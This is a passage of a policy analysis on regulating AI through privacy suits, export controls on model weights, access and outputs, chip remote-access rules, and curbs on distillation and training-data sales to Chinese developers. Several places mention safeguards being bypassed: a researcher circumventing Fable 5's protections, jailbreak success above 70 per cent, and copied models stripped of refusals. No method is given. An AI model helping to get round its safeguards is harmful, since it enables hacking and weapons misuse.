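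Deleting a model takes away what the company gained from the data, even if it never transferred the data to anyone. The remedy applies to the model's development rather than its sale, although the cases often start with a product on the market. It suits a small face recognition model, which a developer can retrain on properly obtained pictures. A large language model learns from a huge mixture of sources, and its developer cannot easily remove the effect of one of them. Deleting the whole model over a small share of its data could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an agency or a judge might well refuse to order it. An order also cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are already public.

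BIPA lets judges grant "other relief, including an injunction", so a private plaintiff could ask a court to order the deletion of a model. A statute could make this easier by naming the remedy and limiting it to cases where the wrongly obtained data made up a substantial part of the training data. Clearview has treated deletion as a serious threat, arguing in its British case in October 2026 that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

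### Whether the suits changed what companies sell

Private suits have changed who can buy from Clearview, but they have not stopped it from making faceprints. Its collection grew from more than three billion images in 2021 to more than 20 billion when it settled with the ACLU. By March 2025 it held more than 60 billion, according to the National Law Review. Cushing and Masnick's *clearview*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, describes US immigration enforcement as among the agencies spending money on Clearview in 2026.

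Facebook is a better example of a company changing its product. It paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case about collecting faceprints without consent, and announced that it would cut back face recognition across the country. Facebook may have had other reasons for the change, but the example suggests that the consent rule in section 15(b) has influenced companies at least as much as the ban on sales.

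The evidence from Photobucket is weaker. By April 2026 its policy promised not to sell or otherwise profit from users' photographs or biometric data, and in August it added a promise not to train AI on their photographs. The *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026) gives no reason for either promise. The first took effect a month after the judge ruled out damages, so fear of damages is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bad publicity or a weak market for the photographs could also explain it.

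BIPA also has an advantage that most rules on AI outputs would lack, because every faceprint belongs to a particular person, who has a reason to sue even before anyone misuses it. If a company sells a customer instructions for a nerve agent, nobody has a comparable claim until there is an attack, and $1,000 per victim would then be far too little. Private suits are therefore better suited to outputs about identifiable people, such as face matches, cloned voices and inferred medical conditions.

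Clearview's five-year ban on selling to Illinois police ends in May 2027, and BIPA's exemption for government contractors will then apply again. The ACLU and its partners promised not to sue over Clearview's practices. They can ask the court to release them from that promise for sales to Illinois agencies only if the ban has expired and a new law restricts those sales.

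## Licensing access and outputs as exports

Suits under BIPA usually come after a company has collected or sold the data. Export law lets the US government act earlier by requiring a licence before a sale, without proof of injury. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department runs separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

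The Commerce Department relied on the EAR for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and no court decided whether it was legal. That depends on what an AI company exports when a foreign customer asks its model a question.

### Weights, access or answers

Model weights fit export law most easily, because they are a file that someone can send abroad. The EAR control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights probably releases technology. Whoever sends the file is the exporter, and a licence would allow a particular recipient to have it.

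Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an AI company in Seattle gives its model weights to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law can treat this as an export to India.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out plans for worldwide licensing of advanced chips and added an entry to the export control list for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and in November 2026 BIS removed the entry for weights. BIS can still require a licence for a particular buyer or use.

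A rule on access treats letting a foreign person use a model as a release of the technology inside it. The exporter is the company that runs the model, and a licence would name the customers who may use it. The Commerce Department relied on this theory in June. The theory's weakness is that customers receive the model's answers but not the technology that produces them.

Whether export rules cover an AI output depends on what it contains. The ITAR control "technical data", which includes information needed to design, produce or operate a weapon. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR distinguishes between information from a person and from a machine. If a model gives a user in Russia a working design for a missile guidance system, the design is controlled in the same way as a stolen blueprint.

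It is less clear who exports a model's output. The EAR describe the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this is the company that built and runs the model, since that company decides who gets an account and what the model refuses. The user receives the information and so can hardly be the exporter.

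| Possible export | Legal definition | Exporter | What a licence would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Technology" under the EAR | Whoever sends the file or gives it to a foreign person | A named recipient's copy |
| Access | A "release" of technology to a foreign person | The company that runs the model | Named customers' use of a named model |
| Output | "Technology" under the EAR or "technical data" under the ITAR | Probably the company that runs the model | Information on one subject for one recipient |

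### Public information and new answers

Both the EAR and the ITAR leave out information that is already public, because a licence cannot keep it from foreign buyers. The EAR exclude "published" information, which the public can get and pass on freely, such as the text of an open website. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower and covers only information released through a listed channel, such as a bookshop, a public library or university research that scientists ordinarily publish.

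Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat public information and need no licence. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something new. For example, it could work out a functioning design for a radar component from ten public papers that each report one relevant measurement, even though nobody has published the design itself. The rules also differ on what counts as public, so a document posted on a website may qualify under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

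Just Security adds that an answer does not become public just because the model is open to the public. The model writes the answer for one person, which makes it closer to a private letter than to a publication. Some answers still fall outside the rules, since a paragraph copied from a textbook stays public however the reader gets it. An answer's status depends on whether its content appeared anywhere before, which a developer cannot easily check for each reply.

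The exclusions also favour companies that release their model weights over those that keep control of them, which might need a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes the irony that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions.

### What four developers' models produced

The Law Reform Institute, a policy research group, tested whether public models could produce information that the arms rules control. It worked with a specialist who had helped the State Department decide which products fall under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

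The institute calls this a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models gave such answers, and nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct. A seriously flawed design might help nobody, and it is doubtful whether it would count as controlled. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid guiding people who want the information, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The finding rests on an expert's judgement, not an official ruling.

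In other ways the tests probably understate the problem. The testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards, although skilled attackers succeed more than 70 per cent of the time, according to research that Just Security cites. The tests also predate the June order, and developers have released stronger models since.

If the institute is right, American AI companies may already be exporting controlled information without licences. Civil liability under the export rules does not depend on fault, so a company could owe a penalty even if a user tricked its model. To comply fully, the company would have to know each user's nationality and location and classify each answer, which can take an expert hours. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in Texas, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia.

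A developer could instead make its model refuse to discuss whole subjects, but the controls cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that the model would be far less useful to honest engineers. Customers could also switch to Chinese models without these limits. The institute therefore wants the government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive weapons technology and looser ones elsewhere, and to consider whether foreign models already provide the same information.

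Export law can also apply to a model that nobody sells. If a foreign employee at an AI company gets controlled information from an unreleased model, that may be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already manage this risk with technology control plans, which restrict who may use a system and record what they do with it. Export law therefore covers some of the internal use that other sale rules miss. It does not help if the model itself causes the harm, or if every employee who uses it is American.

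### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that developers could give the government access for up to 30 days so officials could check for dangerous hacking abilities and other security risks. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with officials on the risks before releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was essentially the more restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Within days, a researcher at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, who worried that attackers could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the same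 weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters usually concern specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used them for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic's letter instead required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

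HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Without nationality checks, it could do so only by shutting off both models worldwide.

The government then eased the order in stages. In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access. Its privacy policy now allows it to collect information about customers' citizenship and nationality.

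During the same weeks, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It had shared the partners' names with officials, and it described the limited release as a short-term step towards a wider one. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review process can be when a developer has just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. The threat of an export order may influence more releases than actual orders do.

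It is hard to judge what the shutdown achieved. The government never publicly explained which foreign military or intelligence uses the models made possible, and if Anthropic was right about the older models, an attacker had alternatives.

### Is access a release?

The June letter cited two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a section of the EAR lets BIS require licences where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

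Whatever their scope, these powers apply only to exports. Harvard Law Review argues that the department could not easily show an export here. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS's own guidance also weakens the department's case. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the three advisory opinions in the table, and Harvard Law Review describes the 2016 rule.

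| Year | BIS's position |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer creates with it and sends abroad |
| 2011 | The company therefore needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data |
| 2014 | Letting people use software online is not an export of the software if they don't download it |
| 2016 | A merely theoretical or potential chance to see technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing |

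The 2014 opinion comes closest to the facts of the June case, since Fable 5's customers used the model online without downloading it. Companies have relied on that opinion to sell online software worldwide without treating each customer's visit as a possible export. A developer could also cite the 2009 opinion to argue that it is not responsible for outputs because the customer who writes the prompt creates the answer. That argument is weaker for AI than for rented computers, because a customer who rents a computer brings the software and the ideas, while an AI model supplies most of the content.

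In 2016 BIS also decided that storing technology on a foreign server is not an export if the owner encrypts it properly. The export happens only when the owner gives a foreign person the means to read it, such as a password. The department could compare this to giving a foreigner an account with Anthropic, although an Anthropic password only lets the customer ask the model questions and does not unlock the technology itself.

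The department could also reply that access effectively transfers the model, because a rival can train a copy on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing access to sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of slowly copying a model by questioning it should make access a release.

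The comparison helps Anthropic with a Canadian in Seattle but much less with one in Toronto, where the 2014 opinion is the better defence. The exclusion for object code applies to foreigners inside the United States, while sending object code abroad has long counted as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms this.

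The government's best reply is that an individual output might itself be controlled technology if someone could use it to develop a controlled item, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested. A foreign user who receives such an output has clearly received something, so the argument about access no longer matters. The department could add that it cannot inspect every output in advance, so licensing access is the only practical way to stop the dangerous ones.

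This would have been a stronger basis for the June letter than the one it used. The letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer or identify the controlled items the models might help someone build. Most of Fable 5's answers would have contained nothing that export law controls. The department would also have been restricting answers the model had not yet written, which looks a lot like the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016. An order listing specific outputs, such as working attack code for certain kinds of software, would have been easier to defend.

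Under the rules as they stood in June, the case against the order is stronger than the case for it, but not conclusive. BIS wrote its advisory opinions about particular facts, and none involved a system that could produce weapons data on request. The EAR's exclusion for published software would not have helped Anthropic much. To rely on it, the company would have had to argue both that it had published the model by letting the public use it and that use reveals nothing about the model.

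BIS could also publish a temporary list entry covering any model with certain abilities, as Mayer Brown suggests. This would treat developers equally and give them notice, but listing a model as a controlled item would not settle whether using it online is an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the Berman Amendment limits those sanctions, as it limits the Data Security Program.

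Legion LegalTech, a legal software company whose employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A ruling might have settled the question, but the company dropped the case first. The government can therefore still claim the power it used in June, and AI companies cannot be sure that it lacks that power.

### Chip controls after the November rule

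The rules on advanced chips have a firmer basis because chips physically cross a border. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A licence requirement is not always a ban, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China and Macau.

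For years, however, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still pay a data centre in another country to run its work on them. Under the advisory opinions on cloud services, this was not an export. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Megaspeed's reported chip deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

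BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, tries to close this gap. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies whose ultimate parent is based there also count. The rule also applies if a data centre buys the chips for another purpose and later starts serving such customers. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Social media companies and online shops can still rent chips to run the software that recommends posts and products.

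The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

This approach avoids the legal problem of the June letter. BIS kept the chip as the controlled item and made the licence depend on what the data centre will do with it, without declaring that renting a chip is an export. Wiley concludes in its alert that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without overturning it.

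The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the threshold works out at 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If they ran at full speed without a break, they would need this long to train a model:

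| Training computation | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) | About 5 months |
| 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) | About 4 years and 3 months |

Real training runs use only part of a chip's speed, so both would take longer. A Chinese company could still train a substantial model without anyone needing a licence, though probably not one of the largest. BIS counts data centres linked to share work together, so a company can't easily split one large training run between them. Like fixed training thresholds, the limit will become less restrictive as algorithms improve.

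The differences between the June order and the November rule matter to anyone drafting a control on access:

| | June order on Anthropic | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Two named models | All chips above a set performance |
| Who needs a licence | One company | Anyone who sends or transfers the chips |
| Buyers affected | Every foreign person | Data centres serving companies from listed countries, and most buyers in five more countries |
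| Notice | A private letter and 90 minutes | A published rule, with 90 days for existing services |
| Exemptions at the start | None | Recommendation software, and US companies in the five countries |

The November rule is more precise partly because BIS has had four years to refine its chip controls. BIS also had to solve the same practical problem, since a data centre must find out who its customers really are. Checking a customer's ultimate parent company is slow, but a cloud company renting out hundreds of chips has far fewer customers to check than a chatbot company with millions of users. BIS has not scrutinised ownership this closely everywhere. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

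According to the BIS (2026) press release, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the controls. It is too early to tell whether it works. BIS issued it as an interim rule, which let the agency skip the usual consultation, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in Virginia.

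### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would fill that gap and settle much of the dispute about the June letter. It would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government license. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item in another location through the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

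Under this definition, a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia would have remote access to them. A lawyer in Toronto who used Fable 5 would arguably have remote access to the model's weights, without the department having to show that anyone had received them. The control list has no entry for weights, but that might not matter, since the EAR apply in principle to almost everything in the United States. Published weights would still be exempt. The bill does not address whether a model's answer can be an export.

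Nobody would need a licence under the bill until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items and customers need one. BIS would also have to keep the relevant committees of Congress informed. Latham & Watkins points out that these regulations could be very broad, although the sponsors mainly want to control chips. The Senate's version mentions access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or surveillance that undermines human rights.

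The bill has also become evidence in the argument over the June letter. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, has said that BIS has no authority to require a licence when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. Mayer Brown infers the same from the bill's existence. A government lawyer could answer that legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and that a bill that has not become law does not change what current law means.

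The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new version was in the Senate Banking Committee in March and was still pending at the end of June.

Congress could also act through the annual defence bill, as it did when it passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the 2019 bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill on 5 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Chip controls remain contentious, and it is unclear whether the final text will include remote access. On 17 November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass a version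 that would not hurt the AI chip industry.

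## When sold outputs and data build a rival model

Chip controls are meant to slow the training of powerful models in China, but a developer there can save some of the computing through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of an American one. The answers one company sells become the buyer's training data, so a rule on selling them also limits how the buyer builds its model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to punish the practice, calls it a loophole in the chip controls.

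### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants its model to review contracts as well as the best model on the market. It writes 50,000 questions, such as whether a particular lease lets the landlord raise the rent, and sends them to the stronger model. It then trains its own model to predict each answer from the question, adjusting the weights in small steps as in ordinary training. After enough examples, its model begins to handle contracts it has never seen in much the same way as the stronger one.

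Developers often train a model on the outputs of another model they own, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The dispute is about companies that do this with a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

The buyer gets the stronger model's behaviour on the kinds of question it asked, including the reasoning steps if the answers show them. It does not get the weights, the design or the training methods. Unlike someone who stole the weights, it also needs a good model to start with, and its model learns little about subjects it never asked about. A weak starting model may copy the style of an expert's answers without learning to answer new questions.

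A rival model trained on a stronger model's outputs may not inherit its safeguards, because the buyer can leave the stronger model's refusals out of the training data. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) gives this loss of safeguards as one of the main reasons for Congress to act.

### What the agencies allege

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of requests.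 The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

Billions of tokens is a small amount for AI training. DeepSeek reported training the base version of its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion is less than a thousandth of that. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion would cost $150,000. The answers are valuable because developers use them in post-training, where a modest amount of good data can greatly change a model. A rule that applied only to very large sales, measured in money or words, could easily miss sales of this size.

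Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, made a similar accusation in November. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which the House Homeland Security Committee also published, presents the results of their joint investigation and finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding is not fully independent confirmation, because the investigation drew on the agencies' advisory, but the committees also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers.

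The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helps them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after the White House first made the accusation in April, noted that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The agencies now say it is central, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Large purchases show that a company finds the answers useful, but not how much worse its models would be without them.

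Some details of the advisory are also hard to follow. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

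By 22 July, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Because of the June export order, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for less than a month by then. Its answers could have improved K3 late in training, but they can't account for most of its development.

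Outside measurements don't settle the question either. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Raschka put the best Chinese model about three months behind this December. The two methods differ, so the gap may not have narrowed. If it has, distillation is one possible reason, and others include better algorithms and data that Chinese companies bought openly. A proper test would train the same model with and without answers from American models, and only the companies that have the data could easily do that.

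### Training data made to order

American companies also sell training data to Chinese developers willingly, and mostly legally. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit specialists to write examples and build practice environments for AI agents. An environment for an accounting agent might contain a simulated company with a mailbox, a set of invoices and working software. The developer's model gets a task, such as finding invoices that the company paid twice, and a program grades the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did on successful attempts.

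These products take a lot of skilled work. According to Dagher, Mercor had 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, each spend five to ten days on one set of simulated firms. A realistic copy of an office messaging system costs about $300,000. Buyers who want to keep an environment from competitors pay four or five times the ordinary price, which would be $1.2 million to $1.5 million for a copy like that.

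The usual estimate is that China's six largest laboratories spend $500 million a year on data services of all kinds, but the basis for this figure is thin. Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, explains that two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, relying on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for practice environments.

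If the figure is roughly right, the six spend an average of about $83 million a year each. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put spending by each of the leading AI laboratories at roughly $1 billion a year, or 12 times as much. The Chinese purchases could still matter. Dagher quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes access to Surge's environments played "a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o. Nobody has published figures showing how much each contributed.

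The two kinds of sale can also overlap. Data companies use leading models to write examples and judge practice attempts, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its staff. A data set sold to a Chinese laboratory might therefore contain an American model's answers, even if the laboratory never opened an account with the model's developer. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

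### Four ways to restrict the sales

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main weakness | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer, by closing accounts or suing | Courts abroad may not help | In use |
| H.R. 8283 | The US government, by naming and possibly sanctioning buyers | Its definition depends on private contracts | Not law |
| Entity List | Exporters, who need a licence to supply a listed company | May not cover online access | No listings over distillation by mid-October |
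| Limits on training data sales | Data companies, by refusing or checking customers | Other countries' suppliers | A proposal |

AI developers' contracts already forbid customers from training competing models on the developers' outputs. A developer can enforce this by closing accounts, but it gains little from suing a company whose staff and assets are in China. Developers could also warn each other about suspicious customers, but they are unsure how much information antitrust law lets competitors share. Just Security recommends official guidance followed by a legal exemption. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, but this would also give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake.

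A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, would add government penalties. As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The buyer must also have done at least one of these things:

- got round the owner's access controls
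- used false or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs

Training is not an attack if the model's owner permits it. The owner therefore largely decides which of its customers are breaking the law, and could allow one competitor to do what it forbids another.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. The President could then freeze their assets in the United States and stop Americans from dealing with them. A group of agencies would also have to decide, within 210 days of the bill becoming law, whether to put attackers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply.

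That duty covers only attacks made after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the first compulsory decision would concern only one month of conduct. The department could still list the six accused companies under its existing powers, but it had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

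The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also filed the text in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). A milder bipartisan proposal would have the government write guidance for companies on resisting distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

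If using a model online is not an export, a company on the Entity List may not need a licence to buy a model's answers. Listing works better against chip sales, and perhaps against sales of practice environments, which are software that the seller may deliver to the buyer. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released a new model in September. The House report describes a US government finding that this was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The listing may have slowed the company, but it didn't prevent the release.

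Dagher's proposal would regulate the data companies instead. The President would issue a new order under the emergency powers used for the Data Security Program, and the Justice Department would then ban sales of made-to-order training data to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, a data company would have to find out who owned the customer and what model the data would train. It would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.

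The rule would apply to data as a service, meaning data that a company makes to a customer's specification, but not to data sets that anyone can download. Dagher argues that this limit would avoid most free speech and Berman Amendment problems, because the government would be restricting a commercial service.

This sale is a fairly good chokepoint. By one count, four American companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market, and they have only a handful of large customers, so the checks are manageable. Tens of thousands of contractors work on the data, and an existing whistleblower programme pays people who report violations of these emergency powers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. A ban would cost some sellers little. Mercor got about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from China, but AfterQuery, a smaller competitor, has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue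 from Chinese customers.

Representative Michael McCaul has suggested a narrower rule. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he wants data companies to stop helping firms on a Pentagon list or lose their US government contracts. This would be simple to administer, but a company with no government contracts could ignore it.

### Research, foreign suppliers and retaliation

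The wording of H.R. 8283 could cover harmless research. Suppose a doctoral student in Paris trains a small model on 2,000 answers from a commercial chatbot to study its political bias, and the chatbot's terms forbid using answers to train other models. Under the bill, the student has carried out a model extraction attack. The bill counts any foreigner who does this as an "entity of concern", wherever they live, and sets no minimum size. An American startup that did the same thing would risk only a lawsuit over the contract.

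Officials would have little reason to pursue the student, and the bill makes sanctions optional. Just Security sees this discretion as a strength, because the President can hold back a penalty in return for better behaviour. But researchers can't plan their work on the assumption that officials will use this discretion well. Maldonado would instead limit the bill to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. These changes would do little to weaken the bill, since the House report accuses the main Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts. She would also require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, which seems wise because much of the public case comes from the companies that were copied.

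The effect on competition is harder to fix. American developers trained their models on text from the web, mostly without asking the people who wrote it, and now want legal protection against others who learn from their models. A ban on learning from outputs would protect established companies if it applied to everyone. H.R. 8283 avoids much of this problem by covering only foreigners, but freezing a Chinese developer's assets could disrupt American companies that built products on its open-weight models.

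The biggest weakness of restricting these sales is enforcement abroad. Just Security describes research suggesting that what a few Chinese laboratories extract reaches others through open-weight models and published methods, and sanctioning one company does not recall those models or methods. A buyer refused training data can turn to suppliers outside the United States. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the Australian company Appen was increasingly serving Chinese developers.

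China's own data suppliers are growing too. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was discussing raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly among the investors. The article puts China's data industry about six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's and says some buyers have blacklisted suppliers for poor data.

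Dagher replies that Chinese suppliers lack quality. He cites an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. He also points out that nobody treats chip smuggling as a reason to export the best chips freely. Raising the cost is enough for his purpose. But the investment in UniPat suggests that America's advantage may not last, and a ban would give Chinese buyers another reason to pay for local suppliers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, an American seller, plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more Chinese customers.

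China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the transfer of their important training data abroad, and according to the House report, Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Dagher treats the consultation as evidence that China, too, sees training data as a strategic asset. The committee chairs treat dependence on Chinese models as a danger in itself. Neither point helps an American company that would lose access to a cheap Chinese model and have to pay more for another, perhaps from a developer that the rule protects.

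### What a delay is worth

Restricting these sales can slow the spread of an ability that one company already has. The House report describes an American developer's finding that Zhipu's September model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If limits on distillation and data had delayed the model by three months, defenders would have had that much longer to repair their software before attackers could get the same help. Nobody knows whether the limits would have caused such a delay.

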